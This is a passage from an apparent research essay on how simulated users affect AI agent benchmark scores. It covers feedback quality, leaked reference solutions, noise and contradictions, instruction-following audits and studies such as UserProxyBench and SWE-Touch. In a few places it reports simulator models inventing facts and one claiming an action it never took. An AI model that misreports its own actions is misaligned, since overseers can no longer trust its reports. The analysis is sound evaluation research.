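Only the last argument depends on the model being capable. Bad advice can be worse than none. Wang and colleagues tested seven models as teachers for GPT-3.5. Feedback from GPT-4 raised its success rate by 15.2 points, but feedback from a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window lowered it by 10.4 points, and feedback from Llama-2-70B-chat lowered it by 14. Models that were better at the tasks weren't reliably better teachers. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct was the worst of the seven at solving the tasks, yet its feedback raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 3.2 points.

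The link is clearer in newer models. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that a model gives better feedback as it gets better at the task itself. On a hard benchmark, GPT-5 reached 82.8% with feedback based on the correct answers and 74.5% with feedback from another model.

Even a strong model can approve bad work when it lacks the answer. In one MINT episode, the agent had to multiply the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0. The agent got −5 instead of 5 because it dropped a minus sign. The GPT-4 teacher praised the work and told the agent to submit it. After the benchmark rejected the answer, the teacher wrongly blamed the formula.

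MINT's teacher normally works without the solution, so the researchers could test what adding it would do. This table gives GPT-3.5's success rate without feedback and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of feedback from GPT-4:

| Feedback | Reasoning | Household chores | Code | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 41.8% | 29.4% | 35.9% |
| "Good" or "bad" only | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |
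| Comments without the solution | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Comments with the solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |

Giving GPT-4 the solution helped with reasoning and nearly doubled the gain on code, but it made feedback on household chores harmful. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the agent's route differed from the solution's. The published solution to one chore, putting two pepper shakers in a drawer, starts by visiting three shelves that hold no pepper shakers, so an agent that went straight to the right counter would depart from it immediately. For tasks like this, a description of the goal would probably be a better reference than a list of steps.

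ConvCodeWorld's novice and expert show how much a reference can add to coding feedback. These are the percentages of problems that four agents solved within ten rounds:

| Agent | No feedback | All tests | All tests and novice | Expert, no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 |
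| CodeLlama-7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 |

GPT-4o wrote both kinds of comments, so the expert's advantage comes from the reference code and the instruction to write as an expert, not from a stronger model. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. The expert's feedback also made some agents harder to tell apart. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was 15.6 points behind GPT-4o without feedback and slightly ahead of it with the expert's help, so builders who want to compare agents may not want the most helpful user.

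Some of that help could be leaked code. *ConvCodeWorld* checked by searching the expert's comments for mentions of the "ground truth code", the prompt's name for the reference. The phrase appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's comments and 51.1% of GPT-4's, which is one reason the researchers chose GPT-4o. They also pasted the reference code into the agent's prompt. GPT-4 then solved 97.9% of the problems, compared with 70% after one round of expert comments, so the comments weren't simply copies of the solution. But the search misses comments that reveal code without mentioning the reference. For example, one comment that the researchers present as acceptable gives the correct function call, including its arguments.

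A simulated user with a good reference may not need to be an especially strong model. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a feedback model the correct answers, plus worked solutions where these existed, and used a filter to mask the final answer in its comments. In their internal tests, GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was about as good as that of the more expensive Claude 3.7 and o4-mini, and much more useful than a fixed script. On a set of competition maths problems, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% after ten rounds of these comments, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

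The reference didn't make up for every weakness in the model giving feedback. Jiang and colleagues also set multiplication problems that applied base-16 rules to ordinary numbers. The model had worked solutions but didn't fully understand the arithmetic, so its feedback was flawed, and no agent scored above 20%.

A reference also helps when benchmark builders keep the same simulated user for years to make results repeatable. The agents being tested will eventually be better at the task than the simulated user. GPT-4's failure to improve its own results suggests that the simulated user's feedback would then be of little use without a reference. With one, the feedback could still include information that the agents lacked.

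## What does noisy or contradictory feedback do to a score?

Even with a reference, a simulated user can approve a broken program, reject a good one, or accept store credit after asking for a refund to a card. These mistakes confound the agent's score by changing it for reasons other than the agent's ability. How much they matter depends on what the score is used for. If they lower every agent's score by five points, each score is misleading, but comparisons between agents still hold. If they lower one agent's score by fifteen points and another's by only two, they can change which agent ranks first.

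### The parts of a score

Let *Y* be the result when agent *a* attempts task *t* with user *u* on run *r*. A simple model splits it into a sum:

$$Y_{atur} = \mu + A_a + T_t + U_u + (AU)_{au} + \varepsilon_{atur}$$

Here μ is the average over all agents, tasks and users. *A* is how far the agent is above or below that average, *T* is how easy the task is, and *U* is how much the user helps or hinders agents in general. The agent–user interaction, *(AU)*, is the extra amount this agent gains or loses with this user. ε is chance, such as the random sampling of each model's words.

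If two agents attempt the same tasks with the same simulated user, the difference between their average scores is

$$\bar{Y}_{1u} - \bar{Y}_{2u} = (A_1 - A_2) + \left[(AU)_{1u} - (AU)_{2u}\right] + (\bar{\varepsilon}_1 - \bar{\varepsilon}_2)$$

The task and user effects cancel, and more runs shrink the chance term, but the interaction term remains. If one agent handles a muddled customer better than the other, that difference stays in the gap between their scores however many times researchers run the benchmark.

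The model has no term for an agent being unusually good at one task, so ε includes that effect. The effect shrinks with more tasks, but not with more runs of the same tasks.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a fuller version of this model to study scaffolds, the software that connects an AI model to its tools. They estimated how reliably benchmarks rank AI models when the scaffold could have been different. Adding unlimited tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097 on a 0-to-1 scale, because every new task would use the same few pairings of AI model and scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

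They didn't vary the simulated user, but the same algebra applies. With unlimited tasks and *n* different simulated users, the reliability of an agent ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AU}^2/n}$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of the agent effect and the interaction. Suppose the interaction varies half as much as the agents' abilities do. The ceiling is then 0.67 with one simulated user and 0.89 with four.

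Researchers have to vary both the agent and the user to measure whether the user's effect on a score depends on the agent. *Lost in Simulation* used GPT-4o as the agent throughout, so it measured only the user's effect. ConvCodeWorld found that the effect does depend on the agent, since swapping the model that played the expert changed which of two agents scored higher.

### Chance in a single run

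A benchmark of 165 tasks, the number that Zhou and colleagues used from τ-bench, leaves plenty of room for chance. If an agent solves 60% of them, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{165}} \approx 0.038$$

or about 3.8 percentage points. For the difference between two independent agents with similar scores, it is √2 times as large, or about 5.4 points. Two equally good agents would therefore differ by more than 5.4 points in about a third of such comparisons. Using the same tasks for both agents helps, because hard tasks tend to defeat both. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.8 points.

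A noisier user mainly affects the success rates. It doesn't widen these margins much, because each episode still ends in one pass or one failure.

### A user who contradicts the task

Suppose two agents solve 80% and 70% of tasks with a consistent user. Another user gives contradictory information in 20% of episodes, and an agent that simply follows along in those episodes will fail.

| User | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Gap |
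|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Contradictory, neither agent recovers | 64% | 56% | 8 |
| Contradictory, weaker agent often recovers | 64% | 66.5% | −2.5 |

When neither agent recovers, the agents rank in the same order but the gap between them shrinks, because each loses a fifth of its successes and the higher scorer therefore loses more points. The benchmark would need about twice as many tasks to show the smaller gap with the same confidence.

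In the last row, the weaker agent notices the contradiction in three quarters of the affected episodes, asks which version is right, and then does as well as usual. Its score is 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75), or 66.5%, which puts it ahead of the stronger agent. It would lead as long as it recovered in more than about 57% of the affected episodes. Repeating the benchmark would only make this new order more certain.

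Whether the new ranking is a mistake depends on what the benchmark is for. Real customers contradict themselves, and an agent that notices is more useful than one that doesn't. The contradictions make the ranking misleading if the benchmark measures whether agents can apply a returns policy, but the ranking may be right if it measures whether they can serve confused customers. Builders have to choose one purpose and state it, because the same score supports different conclusions for each.

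Audits of simulated users usually classify errors only by whether they made success impossible. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) defines a task-critical error as one that can stop even a correct agent, and lists contradictory constraints as an example. Its annotators found task-critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations. Barres and colleagues found critical errors in 13% of airline conversations and errors of any kind in 47%. These audits would classify a contradiction as benign if a careful agent could resolve it, but benign errors can still change a ranking.

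A low rate of contradictory feedback can reorder agents with similar scores. The weaker agent can overcome a 10-point lead like the one above only if contradictions affect more than 12.5% of episodes. If the agents score 80% and 78%, a rate above 2.5% could be enough.

Researchers can also try to correct scores afterwards. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) used a language model to identify the main cause of failed episodes on τ²-bench. Excluding failures caused by the user or the environment raised the success rate from 61% to 75% with human users, and from 22% to 70% with a simulated user called UserLM. Most of the original difference between the two therefore came from something other than the agent. But this correction also discards evidence of recovery. In the worked example, removing the episodes that contradictions ruined would restore the scores of 80% and 70%, and the weaker agent would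 get no credit for rescuing the others.

### Feedback that misjudged the code

Pan and colleagues studied what happened when their simulated user misjudged a program. GPT-4o labeled each piece of feedback according to whether it called the program correct or incorrect, and text-matching rules caught messages in which the simulated user praised the logic but then listed missing cases. They then compared each label with the test results. They had also tried rating how relevant the feedback was, but found the ratings too noisy to use.

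The simulated user's verdict was right 77% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of feedback. Agents often improved even when the verdict was wrong. When the feedback was a sentence or a paragraph, Sonnet-3.5, as the agent, improved equally often after right and wrong verdicts. Pan and colleagues conclude that models are generally robust to such errors.

The experiment can't establish that conclusion, because the errors weren't assigned at random. A simulated user is more likely to approve a broken program when it is nearly right, and a nearly right program is probably easier to fix. The error rates fit this explanation. With paragraph feedback, the verdict was wrong about 2% of the time for Gemma-7B, one of the weakest agents, and 12% of the time for Sonnet-3.5, one of the strongest. These figures also show that the same simulator gave some agents less accurate feedback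 than others.

Feedback can combine a wrong verdict with true details, or a right verdict with useless advice. A message that wrongly approves the airline-lunch program might still mention the seat order, the detail the agent needs. In one published example, the agent had to count circular strings of ones and zeros that contain a given pattern. The simulated user correctly said the program was wrong, but proposed replacing one line with an equivalent one. Stronger agents made their programs worse more often after code feedback with a right verdict than after code feedback with a wrong one.

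The experiment also provides little evidence about users who reject working code, as the simulated user did with the one-line fix to Astropy. The loop stops when all tests pass, so nearly every wrong verdict should be an approval of a failing program.

Random assignment would give a clearer answer. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) uses a suitable design to study feedback from tools. It gives an agent accurate evidence, misleading evidence or none under otherwise identical conditions, so researchers can see whether misleading evidence is worse than none or just less helpful than accurate evidence. The paper finds that the main danger comes from misleading evidence that keeps the agent from recovering. Benchmark builders could run the same comparison with a simulated user by giving the same agent accurate, inaccurate or no feedback.

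### Simulated users that lose track of their goals

Many contradictions start when a simulated user loses track of its instructions. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, examined 52 conversations in which two small models played the user. A third of the failures were confusions, such as asking to return two items when the goal was to return one and exchange the other. Another 23% were direct contradictions. One simulated user made up credit card details when the agent asked for them, although its instructions said it didn't have them.

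Their remedy, user goal state tracking, breaks the goal into parts and gives each a status. "Book a flight" starts as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "You are a private person" starts as aligned and switches permanently to misaligned if the simulated user breaks it. A language model updates every status after each turn. The "attempted" status covers parts that the agent or the system prevented the user from finishing, so these don't count against the simulator.

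By this measure, simulated users failed roughly 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. They did worst on rules about their own behaviour. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the five models tested followed 37% to 46% of these rules.

The simplest version of the remedy, showing the simulator the latest statuses before each reply, raised the average success rate by up to 5.4 percentage points. Training smaller models on the resulting conversations increased the gain to as much as 11.0 points, and reinforcement learning with the statuses as the reward increased it to 14.1. The 14.1-point gain took Qwen-2.5-7B from 61.3% to 75.4% on a set of deliberately difficult goals. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same model rose only from 82.0% to 83.2%.

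The same tracking method supplied the training reward and the final measurement, so the gains may partly reflect simulators learning to score well on that method. People who tracked the goals by hand agreed with about 86% of the statuses it assigned, and with 73% of those for behavioural rules. The study didn't test whether better simulators made the agents' scores more accurate.

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested the version that shows the simulator its statuses and found that it behaved worse than a plain simulator in 14 of 18 comparisons. The paper promotes a rival method and uses its own scoring rubric, but the result casts doubt on whether tracking helps in general.

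Their own method keeps the user's goals on a stack, much like older agenda-based simulators. With Qwen3-235B as the user, it raised the behaviour score on retail tasks from 73.1% to 91.3%, and the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4%. On airline tasks, the behaviour score rose from 75.1% to 87.0%, but the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%. One likely reason is that some simulator mistakes, such as revealing a constraint too early, make the task easier for the agent, and a better simulator makes fewer of them. Other mistakes hurt the agent. Jain and Sandhu found that an agent's pass rate was 52 points lower when the simulated user deviated from its goal.

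*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) gives clearer evidence that a simulated user that drifts from its goal can change a score by itself. The assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so it caused few of the failures. With a plain simulator, 137 of 500 workflows failed, and half the errors in them were goal drift, such as skipping a step or switching to a fallback too early. With a new method for keeping the simulator on track, 34 workflows failed. The failure rate fell by about 21 percentage points, nearly all because of the change in the simulated user.

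### Unreliable users on purpose

Some benchmarks deliberately include unreliable users. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has agents plan 281 trips to US national parks, with GPT-5 as the user. Each trip has firm requirements, such as a maximum budget, and something to optimise, such as the price. Half the simulated users point out when a plan breaks a requirement. The prompt tells the other half not to check, so they may accept a plan that is over budget.

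The benchmark grades the final plan against a database, whether or not the user approved it. An inattentive user should therefore have little effect on the score of an agent that checks its own plans, but a larger effect if the agent relies on the user to catch mistakes. Self-checking is a useful skill to test, but Qin and colleagues don't report how much inattentive users lowered each agent's score. They do report the effects of the simulated user's other traits. For example, agents did worse when the user revealed requirements slowly, but asking an agent to double-check its plan made no clear difference.

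They assign these traits at random, so one agent could get more inattentive users than another. With 281 tasks, the share of inattentive users would typically differ by about four percentage points between two agents. Even if inattentive users lowered success rates by 20 points, this difference would change the gap between the agents' scores by less than one point. Five runs with one agent also gave similar scores, between 31.9% and 35.0% on the strictest measure. The remaining concern is the interaction, which repeated runs of one agent can't reveal.

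COMPASS also has unplanned errors. Human annotators found invented facts in 6.1% of 198 replies from the simulated user. An agent can guard against an inattentive user by checking its own work, but it may be unable to detect an invented requirement.

SWE-Touch measures the interaction directly. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) built it from 200 bug-fixing tasks and describe it in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*. They used earlier attempts by three models to find the code that mattered for each bug. Another agent, which had the correct solution, then wrote a faulty edit to that code, changing seven lines on average.

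Tan and colleagues checked that the tests failed with the faulty edit alone, passed with the correct solution alone, and still failed with both. During an episode, the benchmark applies the edit after the agent reads or changes the relevant code, then sends a message presenting it as the user's work, up to three times in all. The agent can still succeed by undoing the edit.

Nine agents attempted the tasks with and without these edits. The edits lowered success rates by 7.7 points on average, which is the user effect. The last column below gives each agent's departure from that average, which estimates the interaction:

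| Agent | Without edits | With faulty edits | Change | Departure from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | +5.9 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | +6.4 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | −6.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | −8.8 |

MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max started with almost the same score, but MiniMax lost nearly three times as many points as Qwen. MiniMax fell from third place to eighth, while Qwen rose from fifth to third. Some smaller changes in rank could be due to chance, since several agents finished within a point or two of each other.

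Harmless control edits changed the average score of seven agents by only 0.1 points, while faulty edits lowered it by 7.2 points. Sending the message without the edit had small and inconsistent effects. The conflict in the code therefore caused most of the loss, and the interruption caused little of it. Tan and colleagues also found that in 63.3% of runs where an agent failed a task it had solved without the edits, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. Agents that more often revised or removed the edit tended to lose fewer points.

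This is good evidence that agents differ in how well they handle a user's mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how often those differences matter in practice, because Tan and colleagues chose edits that would make the agent fail unless it changed them. They also treated the original bug report as final. A real user who edits the code may want something new, in which case the agent would be wrong to silently reverse the edit.

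### How much noise should a benchmark remove?

Builders have good reason to remove errors that no agent could overcome. Such errors lower every score and shrink the gaps between agents, and the workflow experiment shows that the effect can be large. They also don't test skill, because even a skilled agent can't recover from wrong information it has no way to question.

The case for removing every other inconsistency is weaker. Rankings can stay the same across different simulated users if those users are reasonably competent. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested three versions of an agent with nine user models, and the versions finished in the same order every time. Their average scores were fairly close, at 26.1, 29.5 and 31.1 points, although versions of one agent probably react to users more similarly than unrelated agents do. Simulator mistakes can also be rare. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark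 for tool-using agents, researchers found only 4 wrong replies among the 312 user replies they checked. Neither study shows how ordinary simulator mistakes affect a ranking of unrelated agents. SWE-Touch compares unrelated agents, but with mistakes much more damaging than most.

Contradictions that an agent can resolve are worth keeping if the benchmark is meant to test recovery. The builder should check that the task is still solvable, give every agent the same contradictions, and report these results separately from those with a consistent user. SWE-Touch does most of this. COMPASS combines attentive and inattentive users in one headline score, so an agent that plans well but trusts the user too much can get the same score as a poorer planner that checks its work.

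## Do simulated users follow their instructions?

Builders can decide how much inconsistency to allow only if the simulated user otherwise follows their instructions. Mehri and colleagues had already found that simulated users lose track of their goals. Jain and Sandhu built UserProxyBench, released in September 2026, to test whether simulated users follow their other instructions too. They found that the simulated user broke at least one instruction in about a quarter of the episodes that the agent completed successfully.

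### An all-or-nothing score

UserProxyBench scores the simulated user separately from the agent on τ²-Bench tasks. For each task, the user has a private blueprint containing a persona, a goal, task instructions, and the facts it does and doesn't know. It also has guidelines that apply to every task, including one to "wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it".

The researchers turned these instructions into pass-or-fail criteria. Over *N* episodes, the simulator's User Fidelity Score (UFS) is

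$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\prod_{k} x_{ek}$$

Here *x* is 1 if the user meets criterion *k* in episode *e* and 0 if it doesn't. The product runs over every criterion that applies to the episode, so a single breach makes the episode's score 0. The UFS is the share of episodes without any breach. It therefore magnifies small differences in reliability. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average. If all of them apply and breaches are independent, a simulator that meets each criterion 97% of the time scores about 0.84, while one that meets each 91% of the time scores about 0.58.

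Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, using the blueprint, the guidelines, the user's tools and one sample conversation. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it was based on, be possible to disprove from a transcript, and apply only to the user's behavior. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviewed each set for problems such as duplicates and demands that no user could meet.

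The final 2,141 criteria cover four kinds of fault in the simulated user: making things up, giving information before the agent asks (premature disclosure), departing from its goal, and withholding something the agent requested. Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the user.

Seven models each played the user on 375 tasks (114 in telecom, 50 in airline, 114 in retail and 97 in banking). GPT-5.5 was always the agent.

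### Same agent, different user

The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model it was talking to. The first two columns of figures are averages over the four domains:

| Simulated user | Reward | UFS | Telecom reward | Telecom UFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.965 | 0.711 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.947 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.895 | 0.254 |
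| Gemma-31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.912 | 0.781 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.947 | 0.737 |
| Gemma-26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.833 | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.895 | 0.325 |

This 15-point range is wider than the nine points that *Lost in Simulation* reported, but it shrinks to 7.6 points without GPT-5.4-mini. Each simulator attempted each task only once, so each average reward has a standard error of roughly two points. Chance can't plausibly explain the full range, but it could easily explain the gaps between the top three.

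How well a simulator followed its instructions didn't reliably predict the agent's reward. Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions in more than twice as many episodes as Gemma-31B, yet the agent scored four points higher with Qwen3.6-35B. Price was also a poor predictor of adherence. Sonnet-4-6 cost about ten times as much per conversation as Gemma-31B and followed its instructions less often, though it ran without extended reasoning.

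### Faults that the reward misses

Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 failures. The telecom caller described earlier, played by Qwen3.6-35B, opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," but the agent still succeeded. Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rate with and without this fault for each pairing of simulator and domain. Across pairings, the pass rate with premature disclosure was 4.3 points lower on average, but the median difference was 3.3 points higher, so there was no consistent effect.

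Goal deviation was rarer, with 134 failures, but it was associated with the 52-point drop in the agent's pass rate mentioned earlier. This category includes stopping too early and accepting a result that the instructions rule out. Barres and colleagues give an example of early stopping from τ²-Bench's retail tasks. The agent asked the customer to confirm a change to an order. The customer confirmed, added "Please proceed. Thank you!" and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the change.

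The reward depends mainly on the final state of the world, so it reflects one fault but not the other. If the customer leaves before the agent changes the order, the database is wrong. If a caller volunteers a phone number, the agent can still reach the correct final state, usually with less work. A user who makes the task easier will therefore tend to leave the reward unchanged or raise it, and a raised reward can't be distinguished from one earned by a more capable agent.

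In successful episodes with premature disclosure, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average. One call isn't much work, but these tasks partly test information gathering, and the agent earned full reward while doing less of it. Developers who train an agent on such conversations reward it equally for investigating less. Jain and Sandhu raise this concern but didn't train an agent to test it.

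Other faults can also occur without lowering the reward. In another successful telecom episode, Gemma-26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool for it, and the phone stayed in airplane mode after that message. When the researchers dropped the disclosure criteria, Gemma-26B fell from fourth place on adherence to last, while Qwen3.6-35B rose from sixth to third. Builders choosing a simulator should therefore look at which instructions it breaks as well as its overall score.

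### How far to trust the adherence scores

Opus 4.8 both wrote and graded the criteria, so if it misread an instruction, it could repeat the mistake when grading. The human check was limited to one author, who read ten tasks from start to finish and reviewed 50 more criteria or judgments.

A mechanical check in telecom suggests that the grading missed some faults. The researchers compared the simulated user's tool calls with the actions each task required. In 54 of 658 conversations the user skipped a required action, and 23 of those conversations had still passed every applicable criterion. Counting these omissions would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing their ranking.

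The links between faults and results are also only correlations. A user can accept an inadequate result only after the agent has offered one, so some goal deviations may result from the agent's failure. Similarly, premature disclosure may be more common on tasks that need fewer tool calls anyway, which could explain the missing call. The 52-point figure also uses only pairings with at least five episodes on each side, and few qualify because the 134 failures are spread over 28 pairings.

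People reading the same kind of conversation may count different things as faults. All seven simulators had their lowest adherence in telecom, yet the human annotators working for Barres and colleagues found fewer errors in telecom than in retail or airline. In all eight telecom errors, the user ended the conversation before the agent could transfer the call, and the annotators recorded no premature disclosure in that domain. Their simulated user, GPT-4.1, may have been more careful, or the annotators may not have seen a volunteered detail as an error. In one of τ²-Bench's sample conversations, the agent asks for a phone number, a customer ID, or a name with a date of birth, and the user gives a phone number and a name. A strict grader could object to the name, but most people would consider it an ordinary answer.

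### A fixed list of answers

Giving the simulator less freedom can prevent premature disclosure. *AppWorld-UL* does this for 516 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. The builders start with a task that an agent can finish alone, then remove a detail, make part of the request impossible, or add a condition that requires the user's approval. They store what the user knows as a list of question-and-answer pairs.

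In one task, the agent must attach a workout note to an email but finds two. The user's list includes the question of which note to attach, with the answer that it is the note about motivation. When the agent sends a message, the simulator first matches the message to a listed question, then gives that question's answer in its own words. If no question matches, it gives a stock reply that begins "Find/Decide it yourself".

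The reward alone doesn't show whether an agent passed the tests through a correct guess or a lucky hint. The benchmark therefore counts a task as solved only if the agent passes the usual tests and has asked every question on the list.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2% when GPT-4.1 simulated the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5. Chance could shift a score on 516 tasks by about two points, so the choice of simulator may have had little effect. But all three simulators came from OpenAI, and the paper tested them with only one agent. UserProxyBench, with its much wider range, tested models from several companies.

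The fixed list makes the user oddly unhelpful. In another task, the user wants kites and sleeping pads for a trip, and the list covers only the date of departure. An agent that sensibly asked about colour or budget would get the stock reply, although most shoppers would have an opinion. Only 62.5% of the questions GPT-5.5 asked were on the list. Some of the others were probably pointless, but the researchers don't penalise extra questions because they acknowledge that agents can reasonably ask ones they didn't anticipate. The agent can also take the stock reply as a hint that its question doesn't matter to the task, and a real user's answer wouldn't give that hint.

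A fixed list can still include user mistakes. In one task, the user asks to return everything from the last 32 orders, then corrects the number to four when the agent points out that there aren't that many. Every agent that asks the right questions encounters the same mistake. This control takes a lot of human work. The builders spent about six hours designing, implementing and checking each modification.

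### A second model checks each reply

In *EgoBench*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026) let the simulator write more freely but check each message before the agent sees it. Each of their 1,590 tasks gives the agent a short first-person video and a user who needs help with what it shows, such as a shopper comparing two bottles of wine.

Three model roles produce the user's side of the conversation. An Actor drafts a message. An Evaluator checks that it sounds like a customer, follows the instructions, resists persuasion and corrects the agent's mistakes. If the draft fails any check, the Evaluator explains why and the Actor rewrites it. A Summarizer tracks which parts of the task are finished. King and Flanigan's method also revises faulty replies, but it has one model check its own drafts.

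In one EgoBench example, a student has $10 and wants two bottles of green mineral water, or one if $10 isn't enough for two. When the agent says to increase the budget, a faulty simulated user replies, "Okay, I can use more money to buy 2 bottles." The Evaluator should reject this reply because it abandons the budget.

With Qwen3.5-397B playing the user, the share of conversations with no faulty message rose from 89.4% for a single model to 97.7% for the three-part system. With GPT-5.6-luna, it rose from 94.0% to 96.8%. A language model judged these conversations by the same four standards that the Evaluator enforces, so the gains show better compliance with those standards, not necessarily better conversation. Faulty messages can still reach the agent, because the published algorithm gives the Actor only one rewrite per turn and sends that version even if it fails the second check.

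Eight agents ranked in the same order whichever of the two models simulated the user, although their score changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 3.7. This is better evidence of stable rankings than a test with one agent, though the agents' scores were far apart, from 1.5% to about 35%.

The rules also exclude a lot of normal behaviour. The user is not allowed to change its mind or accept an alternative. It is also not allowed to know a product's name, even when holding the bottle, because naming it would let the agent skip the visual part of the task. If the user drops the word "first" from "the first green mineral water I point to", the message fails.

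Some of the grading standards are hard to defend. In one example, the agent says there isn't enough money for two bottles, and the user replies that it will buy only one. The prompt marks this as a failure because the user should have repeated the whole condition and let the agent work out what to do. Yet a table in the same paper gives "No, I will buy only one bottle" as a correct reply in nearly the same situation. An Evaluator following that prompt could consistently reject a natural answer that fits the user's goal.

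The orderly user can also help the agent. In EgoBench's easier conversational mode, the user raises one step of the task at a time. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 24.8% of tasks this way, but only 8.3% when it received all the instructions at once. EgoBench suggests that the user was partly planning for the agent and correcting its errors. Gemini-3.1-Pro, however, did better with all the instructions at once, solving 41.6% of tasks compared with 36.2% step by step.

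### Repeatable errors

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, control when a simulated user may reveal something. They study emotional-support chatbots, where a simulated user who confides in anyone makes the test too easy. Their user has five levels of trust, which determine whether it may share surface facts, feelings or its deepest worries. Rules sort each of the chatbot's replies into one of eight types and raise, lower or keep the trust level based on the type. The researchers used these rules to generate conversations, then trained a model on both the generated conversations and real ones.

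These rules also have odd consequences. When the simulated user's trust is at its highest level, a bland reply lowers it by three levels and a lecture by only one, though the lecture also makes the user guarded about the topic. A real person might well lose more trust after the lecture.

The experiments also show that checking only the ranking of chatbots can miss a change in their scores. When the researchers replaced their reference simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1, the ranking of 12 chatbots barely changed, but all the scores rose.

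Running the benchmark again wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the same generous user would have produced similarly high scores. Fixing the model, prompt and reference makes results easier to reproduce, but it also preserves any consistent failure to follow instructions, such as a caller volunteering a phone number in every telecom episode.

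## What goes wrong when the simulated user knows the answer?

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still distort a test because its reference contains the answer. It may leak that answer to the agent, or push every agent towards the solution in its reference and reject others that are just as good. It may also react with knowledge that most people asking for help don't have.

### Why "don't reveal the solution" is weak

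Pan and colleagues told their simulated user not to reveal the working code it held. But the same prompt asked for useful feedback, and feedback is useful because it narrows down the answer. Pointing out that the airline-lunch program ignores the seat order gives away part of the solution, yet the researchers wanted the simulated user to say it. The model has to decide how much to reveal in every message while the agent keeps asking. ConvCodeWorld's audit found that GPT-4 mentioned the reference code in about half its comments, which suggests how often a model can misjudge this.

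Withholding the answer is safer. Let *A* be the answer, *K* the material that the simulator receives, and *R* its reply. If the answer can influence the reply only through *K*, then

$$I(A;R) \le I(A;K)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When *K* contains the whole solution, this sets no useful limit, and secrecy depends on the model's behaviour. When *K* leaves the solution out, no question from the agent can extract more than *K* gives away.

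*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) takes this approach. Its agents order food, shop and book travel for 56 invented users, and must work out each user's preferences from old conversations and purchase records. GPT-4.1 plays the user and is given the request but not the preferences behind it. If the agent asks about those preferences, GPT-4.1 is prompted to give vague answers such as "whatever" or "you decide".

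Some tasks also need a fact that the records don't contain. For example, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee before a meeting on the 26th. The agent should ask what time the meeting is. The simulated user then gives a prepared reply saying that the meeting is in the afternoon, and the agent still has to infer that the coffee should be low in caffeine.

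A leaked preference would raise scores, though perhaps not dramatically. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the true preferences for each task, scores improved, but the Claude and DeepSeek models still averaged 51.2% and 52.7%.

The restriction also makes the user less lifelike. The simulated user accepts any suggestion that meets the conditions stated in the request, because it has nothing else to judge by. For example, one of the invented users dislikes Cantonese food, but if that user asked for a restaurant without naming a cuisine, the simulator would accept a Cantonese one. A real person would object, and the agent could then correct its mistake.

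### Limiting the kinds of reply

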